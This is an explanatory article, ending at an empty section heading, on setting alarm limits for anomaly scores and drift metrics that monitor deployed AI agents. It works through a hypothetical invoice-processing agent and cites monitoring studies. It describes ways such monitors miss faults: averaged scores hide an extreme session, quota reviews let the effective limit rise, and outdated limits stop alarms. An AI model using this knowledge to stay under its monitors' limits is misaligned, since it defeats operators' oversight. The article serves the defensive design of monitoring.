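# Alarm thresholds for monitored metrics in deployed AI systems

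## What is an alarm limit, and what do AI monitors measure?

An alarm limit, also called an alarm threshold, is a value that an operator sets in advance for some number, along with a response that must follow when the number reaches it. Smoke detectors and bedside heart monitors have alarm limits. In AI systems, operators set them for monitored metrics, which are numbers that software repeatedly computes from a running system so that a person or an automated system can react to them. Examples include the share of predictions that turned out wrong, the difference between this month's inputs and last year's, and how unusual a single request is.

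Operators need such metrics because tests before release mostly happen under controlled conditions, unlike real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports complaints about current practice, collected for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) at workshops with federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. Participants asked how to establish baselines, the reference periods or data against which operators compare current values. They also wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a correction or a review. One participant found it unclear what the plan is once a monitor has detected an anomaly. So at least some practitioners have metrics but no agreed value at which to act.

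### One reading, from the system to the response

In this hypothetical example, a company's AI agent opens incoming contracts and invoices, pulls out names, dates and amounts, and files the results. All numbers in the example are invented.

Software records which tools the agent called in each session, how many pages it read, and how often it retried a step. A second program turns that record into an anomaly score, a number that rises as the session looks less like those in the reference data. At midnight the program averages the day's scores. During the baseline period, when the company had checked that the agent was working properly, these daily means averaged 12, with a standard deviation of 2 (roughly, the typical distance of a day's value from 12).

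Today's mean is 14. If the company has set an alarm limit, a program compares the 14 with it. A reading that reached the limit would trigger an alarm, and a person or another program would then take the action the company had chosen beforehand, such as pausing the agent or sending its work to a human reviewer. If the company has set no limit, the number just goes on a chart.

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes the same path in control engineering terms (SDLC stands for software development lifecycle). Monitoring tools are the sensors. Drift detectors and evaluation tests are the comparators, which check the readings against a specification. The actuators change the system through retraining, a rollback to an earlier version, a switch to a simpler fallback or a call to a human. Leaving the system alone is also a possible decision. A heating system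 with a thermostat has the same parts, and it can't regulate the temperature unless someone sets one, even if the thermometer and boiler work.

Some responses need no person. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), a study of detectors for images unlike the training data, mentions human intervention as one option, along with moving to a safe state or refusing to give a prediction.

Comparing the daily mean score with a limit can give a right or wrong result. Suppose the document agent's limit is 18. If something has gone wrong with the agent and the mean reaches 18, that is a hit. If something has gone wrong and the mean stays at 15, that is a miss. If nothing is wrong but many odd, harmless scans push the mean to 19, that is a false alarm. On the remaining days, nothing is wrong and no alarm sounds. Lowering the limit to 16 would turn some misses into hits but also some of these quiet days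 into false alarms. Moving the limit always trades one kind of error for the other. Reducing both at once requires a score that separates good days from bad ones more cleanly.

### Alarms, tickets, dashboards and logs

Many metrics cross a limit without anyone needing to act. Google's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the company's handbook on running large online services, accepts three outputs from a monitoring system. An alert means that a human must act immediately. A ticket means that a human must act, but a delay of a few days will do no damage. A log entry is a record for later diagnosis, and nobody is expected to read it until something else gives them a reason to. In a fourth, very common arrangement, the system sends an email when a value passes a limit, and the recipient has to work out whether it matters. The chapter calls this arrangement "fundamentally flawed" and says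 that software should do the interpreting and people should be notified only when they need to act.

A dashboard is a different thing again. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a later chapter, defines it as a summary view of a service's core metrics, and adds that teams avoid any arrangement in which somebody has to stare at a screen waiting for trouble. (That chapter uses "alert" more loosely, for any notification meant for a human, tickets and emails included. "Alarm" is the better word for the strict sense, in which a response has to follow, and industrial safety standards build their formal definition on the same idea.)

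So the document agent's 14 is a dashboard figure when it is on a chart, and the individual session scores behind it are log entries. Neither can become an alarm until somebody writes down a value and what to do when the score reaches it. The same chapter also has a rule that, outside of narrow security audits, engineers should never trigger an alert just because "something seems a bit weird". This is awkward for anomaly scores, because weirdness is more or less what they measure. An operator who wants to put an alarm on one has to find out first how unusual behavior must be before it matters.

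### Three kinds of monitored metric

The most direct way to monitor a system's performance is to compare its predictions with later outcomes and count the errors. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that for medical diagnosis and risk-scoring models, the true labels are often late, expensive or missing altogether. An overall error rate can also hide a problem in one group of patients. If the error rate is 30% for a tenth of the patients and a little over 2% for the rest, the overall rate is only 5%.

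Drift statistics can be computed without waiting for outcomes, because they don't use them. Drift is a gradual change from the baseline in the inputs, the outputs or the performance, and a drift statistic measures how much a recent batch of data differs from a baseline batch. Dolin and colleagues treat the comparison as a hypothesis test, which starts by assuming that both batches come from the same distribution, $p_{t_0} = p_{t_1}$. Software computes a statistic $T$ from the two batches and rejects the assumption if $T > c$, where $c$ is a critical value that keeps the rate of false rejections at a chosen level.

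The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of the tests on their list, compares two batches on a single variable, such as patient age. For every age, it computes the share of each batch at or below that age, and $T$ is the largest gap between the two shares. $T$ can't exceed 1, but interpreting it still requires knowing the batch sizes. With 100 patients in each batch, the usual critical value is about 0.19, so a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 in each, the critical value falls to about 0.019, and the same gap is far larger than chance would usually produce.

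A real change in the data need not be a problem. For example, a clinic may start to see older patients whom the model handles well. Dolin and colleagues therefore test performance separately. Their test signals only if performance has dropped by more than a margin $\tau$, written $M_{t_0} - M_{t_1} > \tau$. The user chooses $\tau$ as the smallest drop that matters clinically.

A statistic computed only on the inputs can also stay flat while errors rise. Dolin and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, where the inputs change (the older patients), from label shift, where the mix of outcomes changes (flu season), and concept drift, where the inputs stay the same but the right answer for a given input changes, for instance because of a new medical guideline. Under pure concept drift, the operator can't detect the rising errors from the inputs and needs the labels that were missing.

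Scores on single inputs or sessions arrive soonest, sometimes early enough to stop a running session. For systems built on language models, Alenezi's list of things to observe includes trace histories (records of the steps an agent took), guardrail triggers (times when a safety filter intervened), cost and user feedback, but Alenezi says little about which values are bad. Dolin and colleagues deliberately exclude language models because they consider monitoring an unsolved problem even for simpler predictive models.

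The document agent's daily mean combines the last two kinds, because it averages session scores into one figure for the whole batch. Averaging makes the reading steadier, but it can hide an extreme score. If the agent ran 200 sessions in a day, with 199 of them averaging 12 and one scoring 500, the daily mean would be 14.4, which would look ordinary on the chart.

### What a score of 14 means

Whether a daily mean of 14 is high depends on the agent's baseline. For the document agent, 14 is one standard deviation above the baseline mean. If its daily means follow a bell curve, about one healthy day in six, or roughly five days a month, is at least that high. For a second agent whose daily means average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, 14 would be nine standard deviations above the mean, and something would almost certainly have changed.

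An anomaly score of 14 doesn't by itself show whether an alarm is warranted, because most anomaly scores are unbounded and uncalibrated. An unbounded score has no maximum, so its size doesn't show how close a problem is. The values of a calibrated score correspond to known frequencies. For example, if a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Raw anomaly scores don't correspond to known frequencies in this way.

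The Mahalanobis distance is a common one. A neural network turns an input $x$ into a list of internal numbers, its features $\phi(x)$. From the training data one computes the average features $\mu$ of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which captures how the features vary, separately and together. The distance is then

$$d(x) = (\phi(x) - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu)$$

and the score is the distance to the nearest class. With a single feature this is just the squared number of standard deviations from the average. It is zero at the average and grows without end. (Even the direction is a convention. Müller and Hein put a minus sign in front, as does *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), so that in their notation low scores are the suspicious ones.)

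If the features follow the bell curve that the method assumes, the typical distance of a normal input equals the number of features, so a distance of 14 means different things in different networks. With ten features, about one normal input in six has a distance of 14 or more, compared with about one in 1,100 with two features. One of the networks that Müller and Hein test has 1,024 features, so a normal input would have a distance near 1,024, and 14 would be abnormally low.

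Converting distance to frequency this way assumes that feature values follow a bell curve, and often they don't. In several of the networks that Müller and Hein examined, extreme values were far more common than a bell curve would predict. As a result, the same formula and false alarm rate can produce very different miss rates. When they set the limit so that 95% of normal images passed, which fixes the false alarm rate at 5%, 58.2% of images from outside the training classes also passed in one network, compared with 31.3% in another that was slightly less accurate at its ordinary job. Müller and Hein trace much of this to the length of the feature list, treated as a vector. In the affected networks, inputs with small feature values get small distances whatever they depict, which is why plain black images often pass as normal. Rescaling every feature list to length one before computing anything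 consistently improved detection across 44 networks. It also changes the scale of the distances, so the alarm limit would have to be set again.

Reconstruction error has a cruder version of the problem. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress normal inputs and rebuild them, and its reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences between the original and the rebuilt copy. This error tends to be larger for inputs unlike the training data, but it also grows with the number of values in the input and depends on their units. If an image's pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, an equally good reconstruction has an error 65,025 times as large.

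A classifier's raw outputs, its logits, are also unbounded, and only the differences between them matter. If the top class has a logit of 14 and its single rival has 13, the standard conversion to probabilities (the softmax) gives the top class 73%. If the rival has 2, it gives more than 99.999%. These percentages have a maximum, but they may be more misleading than logits because they look like probabilities and needn't be calibrated either. Müller and Hein point out that classifiers often give confident wrong answers to inputs unlike anything in their training data.

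Muhr, Affenzeller and Küng (2023) observe in *A Probabilistic Transformation of Distance-Based Outliers* that distance scores are hard to interpret, which makes it hard to set a cut-off between normal and abnormal without further context. The usual fix is to convert the score using baseline data. *Merlion* (2021) describes a time-series software library that does this by rank. The library finds the share of baseline scores that are smaller in magnitude than the new one, then reports the value z for which the same share of a standard bell curve lies between −z and z. If 95% of baseline scores are below 14, a score of 14 becomes 1.96, whichever detector produced it.

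A converted score like that gives only how often a *normal* input would score so high. The probability that *this* input is faulty also depends on how rare faults are. Even specialists confuse the two. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks* (2019) trains a network to give normal objects scores around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, then interprets a score above 1.96 as a 5% probability that the object came from the normal process. This is a mistake because, if faults are rare enough, most of the objects scoring above 1.96 are normal.

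*Robust Statistical Scaling of Outlier Scores* (2024) argues that the usual statistical methods for turning scores into probabilities are less accurate for outliers than for ordinary points. This is a problem for setting alarm limits, because the readings that should trigger an alarm are the outliers. The paper proposes estimators that extreme values distort less, and reports that they can give better probabilities.

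## Does a score with no fixed scale need an explicit limit?

A score with no fixed scale needs an explicit limit if somebody has to act on it. The person in charge of the document agent has to use the score to decide whether to keep the agent running. If she lets it run at 14 and 15 but pauses it at 17, she has a limit between 15 and 17, even if she has never thought of it as one. Her colleague on the weekend shift may have a limit of 20. Because neither limit is written down, nobody can compare them, and both can rise as people get used to higher scores.

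When no limit is stated, people can set very different ones for themselves. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes a 1970s US Air Force study that took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians looked for cracks with ultrasound and 133 with eddy currents, an electromagnetic method. Each technician answered yes or no. The share of uncracked specimens that a technician called cracked ranged from none to nearly all. Differences in skill explain part of this range, since accuracy also varied widely between bases. But a technician who rejects almost every uncracked specimen must also be demanding far less evidence than one who rejects none.

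Even on a calibrated scale, people can disagree about when to act. Swets and colleagues cite a survey that asked medical directors of AIDS counseling and testing centers how probable an infection had to be before they would discuss a shorter life expectancy with a patient. A quarter would do so once the probability passed 15%, while half wanted at least 95%. The directors could at least have seen that they disagreed. If two people watch an anomaly score and one would act at 16 and the other at 20, they may not discover the difference until something goes wrong.

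Setting the limit beforehand also keeps people from choosing it after they have seen the score. Suppose the score is 17 on the day before a big customer's deadline, and someone suggests that month-end invoices always look odd. He may be right, but if the written limit is 16, he has to make the case for overruling it. Researchers face the same temptation. *ContraLog* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in computer log files, uses the 95th percentile of normal training scores as the limit on all three of its datasets. It then uses the test labels to work out which percentiles would have been best (96.10, 97.86 and 96.70). An operator can't choose a limit that way because tomorrow's logs have no labels.

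### The decision rule

Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for electronic signals, includes a rule for where the limit should be. Let $p$ be the probability that something is wrong before anyone looks at the score $x$. Let $L(x)$ be the likelihood ratio, which is how common a score of $x$ is on faulty days divided by how common it is on normal days. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a fault after seeing the score are

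$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times L(x)$$

Raising the alarm is cheaper on average than staying quiet if these odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging gives the rule, which Swets and colleagues credit to a 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. The operator should alarm when

$$L(x) > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

Suppose the document agent has a fault on one day in a thousand, and a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm. The right-hand side is then 999/500, or about 2, so the company should alarm at any score that is at least twice as common on faulty days as on normal ones. If faults occur on only one day in 10,000, the right-hand side rises to 9,999/500, or about 20, so a rarer fault requires stronger evidence.

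In both cases, the probability of a fault at the limit itself is 1 in 501, because the costs alone determine it. With these costs the company should pause the agent on a 0.2% chance that something is wrong, and nearly all the alarms close to the limit will be false. (Whether people keep responding to such alarms is a separate question, which the rule leaves out.)

The losses from a miss and from a false alarm are both differences. The loss from a miss is how much worse it is to miss a fault than to catch it. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) point out in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* that little may be lost by failing to diagnose a disease that has no effective treatment. Likewise, if the company can't do anything about a fault, missing it is no worse than catching it. As the loss from a miss falls to zero, the right-hand side grows without bound, and no score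 justifies an alarm.

Base rates can move the best limit a lot. Kaivanto and Steel apply the rule to tuberculosis screening with a cost ratio of 1 to 400, which they take from a 1971 study and assume to be the same in every country. At 5 cases per 10,000 people, their figure for the United States, the required likelihood ratio is 5. At 87 per 10,000, the rate in Lusaka province in Zambia, it is 0.28. With a fairly weak test, the best limit would give a false positive to under 2% of healthy people in the United States and 78% in Lusaka.

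The rule can also justify a seemingly absurd number of false alarms. The US Federal Aviation Administration once considered a detector that would catch 95% of plastic explosives in luggage and wrongly flag 5% of harmless bags. Swets and colleagues quote an estimate of 5 million false alarms for each real bomb. That would be worth it if missing a bomb cost more than 5 million times as much as checking a bag. If a check cost $20, finding one bomb would cost $100 million, arguably less than the loss of a full airliner.

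### Why 14 can't go straight into the rule

The rule requires a likelihood ratio, so the company can't use an anomaly score of 14 directly. To calculate the ratio, it needs to know how common a 14 is on both normal and faulty days. The document agent's baseline shows only how common it is on normal days, because it contains no faulty ones.

This missing half can change the results. The table gives results for two invented kinds of fault, one that raises the agent's average score from 12 to 18 and another that raises it only to 14. It assumes that scores always follow a bell curve with the baseline's standard deviation of 2, and that a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm.

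| Average score on faulty days | Likelihood ratio at 14 | Limit if p = 0.001 | Limit if p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.22 | 15.5 | 17.0 |
| 14 | 1.6 | 14.4 | 19.0 |

A reading of 14 is evidence against the first kind of fault, since it is more than four times as common on normal days as on days with that fault, but it is weak evidence for the second kind. Converting the score to a percentile of the baseline wouldn't show how common the reading is when the agent has a fault.

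Knowing that a score is good doesn't help to set its limit either. Researchers usually measure the quality of an anomaly score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 1,000 to every score leaves it unchanged but raises the right limit by 1,000.

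Kaivanto and Steel illustrate this with a score that averages 0 for normal cases and 2 for faulty ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. Its AUROC is 0.92. A limit of −0.5 catches 99% of faults and gives false alarms on 69% of normal cases. A limit of 1 catches 84% of faults with false alarms on 16% of normal cases, and a limit of 2.5 catches 31% with false alarms on about 1%. An operator who knows only the AUROC could get any of these results.

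### How much the threshold matters in cloud monitoring

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Anomaly Detection in Real-World Cloud Telemetry*, Dhyani and Mukherjea (2026) tested six detectors on four and a half months of records from IBM's cloud console. The readings were taken every five minutes, and each contains about 117,000 measurements. They converted each detector's output to an "anomaly likelihood" between 0 and 1 and set the alarm threshold at 0.9973. At that threshold, each detector caught 4 to 6 of the 18 incidents and produced 66 to 163 false alarms.

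The word "likelihood" is misleading here. The quietest detector caught 5 incidents and raised 66 false alarms, so about 7% of its alarms were right, even though all of them scored above 0.99.

Dhyani and Mukherjea then varied the threshold and measured the results on the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, which rewards early detection and penalizes false alarms. A detector that never alarms scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. Lower thresholds raised the score but also sharply increased false alarms, while very high ones missed incidents. They chose 0.9973 because it produced few false alarms and small changes around it made little difference. They don't describe using separate data to choose the threshold, so the published results may be better than it would achieve on new data.

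Even a well-chosen threshold applies to only one way of computing the score. In another comparison, with the threshold still at 0.9973, Dhyani and Mukherjea changed how they converted one network's errors into likelihoods, replacing the mean and standard deviation with measures less affected by extreme values. The number of normal readings that crossed the threshold rose from 250 to 3,318, or about 36 a day, and the benchmark score rose from 17 to 41. When they also required an anomaly to persist before it triggered an alarm (and rescaled the errors, which made no difference by itself), false alarms fell to 66 and the benchmark score to 21.

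Dhyani and Mukherjea prefer this quieter version, and most on-call engineers would probably agree. But the noisy version caught 125 of 873 anomalous readings and the quiet one only 5, with 27 extra false alarms for each extra reading caught. The noisy version is better if missing an anomalous reading is more than 27 times as bad as a false alarm. This count is crude, because many readings can belong to the same incident. Dhyani and Mukherjea mention the harms of false alarms, such as needless scaling and tired engineers, but they don't quantify the harm of either kind of error.

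Islam and Miranskyy (2026), in *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets*, used the same IBM records but allowed less hindsight in choosing thresholds. They set every threshold on training-period data, then ran each detector once on the later data. None of their five detectors scored above 0. The two studies prepared the data differently, so the choice of threshold may explain only part of the difference in their results.

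### Objections to a stated limit

Setting the limit this way requires a value for $p$, two costs and the scores of faulty days, and for a new AI agent the company may know none of them. A written limit can still be checked, even though 18 may well be as arbitrary as 16 or 20. A person who decides by eye is guessing the same quantities without noticing. Kaivanto and Steel show how to work backwards from a limit to the cost ratio that would justify it. If faulty days average 18, a score of 18 is about 90 times as common on faulty days as on normal ones. With a fault on one day in a thousand, a limit of 18 is right only if a miss is about 11 times as costly as a false alarm. A manager who thinks the ratio is closer to 500 can then see that the limit is too high.

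Swets and colleagues write that "any threshold implies some cost-benefit structure". The implied costs may not be what anyone had in mind, since people also choose numbers out of convenience or habit, as Kaivanto and Steel acknowledge. Working out those costs also requires some idea of what faulty days look like. Without that, the company can still decide how many false alarms it will tolerate and use normal days alone to estimate how many a given limit would cause.

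Another objection is that experts know things that a limit doesn't account for. In a standard example from psychology, a very accurate formula gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the movies tomorrow, but someone who has just heard that he broke his leg should ignore the formula. Similarly, an engineer might know that today's strange documents came from a new scanner.

The evidence on expert judgment that Swets and colleagues review is mixed. Local weather forecasters consistently improve on computed predictions of temperature and rain. General radiologists reading mammograms had an AUROC of 0.81 on their own and 0.87 with the help of a statistical rule, while the rule alone had 0.85, so their judgment seems to have added a little. Clinicians who predicted patients' violence without such a rule did only modestly better than chance for men and no better for women. The developers of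 one violence-prediction rule first thought clinicians' adjustments might help but later concluded that they hurt. One likely reason for the difference is that forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, while people who watch an AI agent's anomaly score often never find out.

With a limit in place, the expert can still use her judgment. When the score reaches 18, somebody has to look, but the expert decides what the reading means. If the response is automatic, such as pausing the agent, she decides whether to restart it. She can also raise the alarm herself at 13 if she knows something worrying. Many law schools work in a similar way. They presume to admit applicants above one cutoff and to reject those below a lower one. Committee members study the files in between most closely, and an unusual fact can overturn either presumption.

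A team might also avoid setting a limit by reviewing a fixed number of the highest-scoring cases each day. Suppose the company's staff read the 10 most anomalous of the agent's 200 daily sessions. They need a score that ranks sessions well, but no calibration or cost estimates, and their workload stays the same. The reviews also produce labeled examples of faults, which the company needs if it wants to set a proper limit later.

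But a quota always yields ten sessions, whether all 200 went perfectly or all went wrong. Suppose the tenth-highest session normally scores 20, and a bad software update adds 10 to every session's score. The ranking doesn't change, so staff read the same ten sessions as before. In effect, the limit has moved from 20 to 30. If the company had fixed the limit at 20, every session that used to score 10 or more would have reached it, and the jump in alarms would have been hard to miss.

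Careful reviewers might still notice that the ten sessions look worse than usual. To rely on that, though, the company would have to record what share of the reviewed sessions were faulty and set an alarm limit on that share, which is a different metric.

The best-supported objection to a fixed limit is that it becomes outdated. Islam and Miranskyy examined recordings of large data-processing jobs, with 2,283 measurements per reading, into which other researchers had deliberately introduced faults. In one recording, a neural network with a threshold from the training period scored 95 out of 100 on the later data. In a recording of another job, the same kind of network scored −159 because the normal readings had moved away from the training data and set off repeated false alarms.

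How quickly a fixed threshold becomes outdated depends partly on the score it is applied to. Across all recordings of the second job, a simpler method called an isolation forest scored 47 with a threshold set in the same way, while all four neural networks scored thousands of points below zero. Islam and Miranskyy say the isolation forest is less sensitive to a gradual shift in all the measurements at once. Their results suggest that they go too far in concluding that no single fixed threshold can separate normal from abnormal readings after such a shift, whatever the detector.

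A limit can also become unsuitable when its use changes. Swets and colleagues report that manufacturers chose the thresholds of early HIV tests for screening donated blood, and that nobody changed them when clinics began using the tests to diagnose people. Infection rates among the groups tested ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000. If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, the likelihood ratio required to call a result positive is over 3,000 for the group with the lowest rate and close to 1 for the group with the highest.

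These are good reasons to date a limit, record the baseline behind it and recheck it whenever the system or its users change. They don't justify going without one, because a limit that someone only keeps in their head also goes out of date, and nobody can look up when it was last right. An outdated limit that is too low is easy to notice, because an operator who expected one alarm a week and gets fifty a day knows that either the agent or the data has changed. It is more dangerous for a limit to become too high, for instance after an update that lowers all the scores, because then no alarms go off.

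### Metrics that need no limit

Many metrics don't need an alarm limit. Staff look at the document agent's tool calls, page counts and retries only after an alarm, to find out what went wrong. Separate limits on each would mostly add alarms about problems that the anomaly score already covers, and people respond less well the more needless alarms they get. A new metric can also go without a limit for its first few weeks, while the company collects a baseline, as long as somebody has decided when that period ends.

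A simple way to decide whether a metric needs a limit is to imagine that it tripled overnight and nobody reacted. If the agent's error rate tripled, the company would consider failing to react a mistake, so the error rate needs a limit. If the number of pages read tripled because a customer had sent longer contracts, and errors and anomaly scores didn't change, probably nobody would mind, so the page count can stay in the log without a limit.

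## How can a limit be set without examples of failure?

A company whose agent has never failed can still set a limit from normal scores alone. It decides how many false alarms it will tolerate, then chooses the limit that would produce about that many. Methods differ mainly in how they estimate the top end of the normal scores, where the limit has to go and data are scarcest.

### From a false alarm rate to alarms per day

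The false alarm rate $\alpha$ is the share of normal readings that reach the limit. A system with $N$ normal readings a day produces $N \times \alpha$ false alarms a day on average, so the same rate can mean very different workloads. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a limit on the document agent's daily mean gives a false alarm about once every three years. If the company grows and the agent runs 10,000 sessions a day, a limit with the same rate on each session's score gives 10 false alarms a day.

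Monitoring more metrics also increases the number of alarms. *Scalable Context-Aware Graph Attention for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Large-Scale Mobile Networks* (Malacarne, Hoel-Høiseth and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that a national mobile operator runs on its network. Two gateway machines each report 205 counters every five minutes, or about 118,000 readings a day in total. If every counter had a limit and 1 in 1,000 readings set off a false alarm, these two machines alone would produce about 118 false alarms a day.

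Starting from the staff's workload is often easier. If the company's staff can look into 10 false alarms a day and the agent runs 10,000 sessions a day, the limit can allow a false alarm rate of 0.001. That rate is only an average. Normal scores from the same day tend to rise and fall together, so staff may get 70 false alarms on one day and none for the rest of the week.

### A percentile of the normal scores

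The simplest method is to set the limit at a high percentile of the baseline scores. For a false alarm rate of $\alpha$, a fraction $\alpha$ of those scores should lie above the limit. With 1,000 baseline sessions and a rate of 1%, the limit is about the tenth-highest score.

In *Detecting bus delays and service anomalies in Niterói*, Germano and Campelo (2026) flag unusual bus trips in a Brazilian city without any records of disruptions. They set the limit at the 95th percentile of all trips' scores, which gives about 57 alerts a day, a number they think an operator could review. They call the 5% an "inspection budget" and don't claim that 5% of trips were abnormal.

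A percentile works whatever the distribution of scores. It assumes only that the baseline contains only normal sessions and that future normal sessions will resemble them. Its weakness is that it depends on the few highest scores, which would have been different if the company had collected another 1,000 normal sessions. In nine out of ten such baselines, the true false alarm rate at the tenth-highest score would be between about 0.5% and 1.6%, so the company would get from 54 to 157 false alarms a day when it had planned for 100. The method doesn't work for much lower false alarm rates, because no percentile can be above the highest score in the baseline.

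Undetected faults in the baseline also raise the limit. Suppose 1% of the baseline sessions had undetected faults, and these sessions had the highest scores. A limit at the 99.5th percentile would then miss half of future faults of that kind.

### The mean plus a number of standard deviations

Many teams instead set the limit at $\mu + k\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the baseline scores. The limit of 18 for the document agent's daily mean uses $k = 3$. This method uses every baseline score, so even a small baseline gives a fairly stable limit. But to turn $k$ into a false alarm rate, teams must assume a distribution for the scores, usually a bell curve.

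On a bell curve, 0.135% of values are more than three standard deviations above the mean. With 10,000 sessions a day, that gives 13.5 false alarms. Now suppose that the session scores follow an exponential distribution, in which low scores are the most common and the frequency falls by the same factor with each further step up. The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, so the limit is at four times the mean, and the share of scores above it is

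$$e^{-4} \approx 0.0183$$

The same rule then gives 183 false alarms a day. In the worst case, the share above $\mu + k\sigma$ is $1/(1+k^2)$, by Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution. For $k = 3$ this is 10%, or 1,000 false alarms a day.

Squared distances and reconstruction errors can't go below zero and often have a long upper tail, so the bell curve is a poor guess for them. Daily means are safer, since averages over many sessions tend to be closer to a bell curve than the sessions themselves. Taking the logarithm of the scores first can help too. Germano and Campelo did this, then tried a limit of 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, which should flag 5% of trips on a bell curve. It flagged 6.8%. (They calculated the limit for each day from the other days, so differences between days may explain part of the excess.)

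A few extreme baseline scores can also push this kind of limit far too high. Suppose an unnoticed fault raised the document agent's daily mean to 60 on one day of its 30-day baseline. The baseline mean rises from 12 to 13.6 and the standard deviation from 2 to about 9, so the limit rises from 18 to about 40. The median and similar measures are less affected by extreme scores, but switching to them means choosing $k$ again, or false alarms can multiply as they did in Dhyani and Mukherjea's cloud study.

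### Fitting a curve to the tail

To set a limit for very rare false alarms, the company has to estimate how common normal scores are beyond the highest it has seen. It can do that by fitting a curve to the baseline scores and extending it. Malacarne and colleagues use the exponential distribution. For each counter on each machine, they calculate the mean error $\hat\theta$ of their model's predictions and reconstructions on data that they held back from training, and set the limit at

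$$\tau = -\hat\theta \ln(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of normal errors that should fall below the limit, so the false alarm rate is $1-p$. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, the limit is 6.9 times the mean error. The rule needs one number per counter, which is convenient for an operator with thousands of machines and no labeled failures.

If the true tail isn't exponential, the false alarm rate can be far from its target. Suppose the company uses this rule to set a limit meant to give 10 false alarms a day on 10,000 sessions. If the share of scores above a given value shrinks only with the cube of that value (a Lomax distribution with shape 3), the company gets about 113 a day. If the scores are the absolute values of a bell curve centered on zero, it gets about one every eight years. The second error may be more dangerous, because the limit is far higher than necessary and more faults can go undetected.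 Malacarne and colleagues compared their choice with the gamma distribution, a more flexible family. The gamma fitted slightly heavier tails on the radio network, but they judged the gain too small to justify the extra complexity.

The peaks-over-threshold method, which Siffer and co-authors adapted to streaming data in 2017, makes a weaker assumption. The analyst picks a fairly high score $u$ and ignores everything below it. For most distributions, extreme value theory shows that if $u$ is high enough, the amounts by which scores exceed $u$ approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. This has a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $\gamma$. A shape of zero gives an exponential tail, and a positive shape gives a heavier one. If $N_u$ of the $n$ baseline scores exceed $u$, the limit for a false alarm rate of $\alpha$ is

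$$z = u + \frac{\sigma}{\gamma}\left[\left(\frac{\alpha n}{N_u}\right)^{-\gamma} - 1\right]$$

Suppose 200 of 10,000 baseline sessions score above 30, and the fit gives $\sigma = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.1$. For a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the limit is 47.5. With 200 scores to fit, an estimate of the shape $\gamma$ is typically off by about 0.08, so the true shape could easily be 0 or 0.2. Those shapes would change the limit only slightly, to 45 or 50.5. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, which no percentile of this baseline could provide, the formula returns a precise-looking limit of 87. But a shape of 0 gives 68 and a shape of 0.2 gives 119, and 200 scores are barely enough to distinguish between them.

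Choosing $u$ is also hard. If it is too low, ordinary scores distort the fit, and if it is too high, few scores are left to fit.

Malacarne and colleagues compared simple exponential limits with peaks-over-threshold limits on seven months of public data from a mobile network, in which experts had marked the anomalies in 12 metrics. They applied both kinds of limit to the same neural network's scores and measured the results with F1, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of anomalies caught and is 1 for a perfect detector. The exponential limits averaged 0.65 and did better on 9 of the 12 metrics, while the peaks-over-threshold limits, which rest on a more general theory, averaged 0.49. The comparison covers only one mobile network and one set of scores, though, and F1 doesn't show which method came closer to its target false alarm rate.

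### Conformal p-values

Conformal methods avoid fitting a curve by using only ranks. The company sets aside $n$ normal sessions as calibration cases and scores them. When a new session has a score of $s$, a program calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores} \geq s}{n + 1}$$

and raises an alarm if $p \leq \alpha$. For example, if 3 of 1,999 calibration sessions scored at least as high as the new one, then $p = 4/2{,}000 = 0.002$.

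This works because a new normal session is equally likely to have any rank among all $n+1$ sessions, provided they are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change the probability of the data. The chance that the new session is among the top $k$ is $k/(n+1)$. So the false alarm rate is at most $\alpha$, whatever the distribution of the scores and however bad the model that produced them.

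The smallest possible $p$ is $1/(n+1)$, which a session gets by scoring higher than every calibration case. To raise an alarm at 0.001, the company therefore needs at least 999 calibration cases. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) writes the same rule as a limit on the score. It adds one imaginary calibration score of infinity to the real ones and takes a percentile of the list. For a rate of 0.001, the limit is the highest real score when there are 999 real scores, but with only 998 the limit is infinite and no alarm can sound.

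The guarantee needs only 999 cases, but it is an average over all the calibration sets the company might have collected. With 999 cases and 10,000 sessions a day, nine out of ten calibration sets would give between 0.5 and 30 false alarms a day. The range narrows to between 5 and 16 with 9,999 cases, and to between 8 and 12 with 99,999. A company that wants close to 10 false alarms a day therefore needs far more than 999 cases.

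### Limits that move with time

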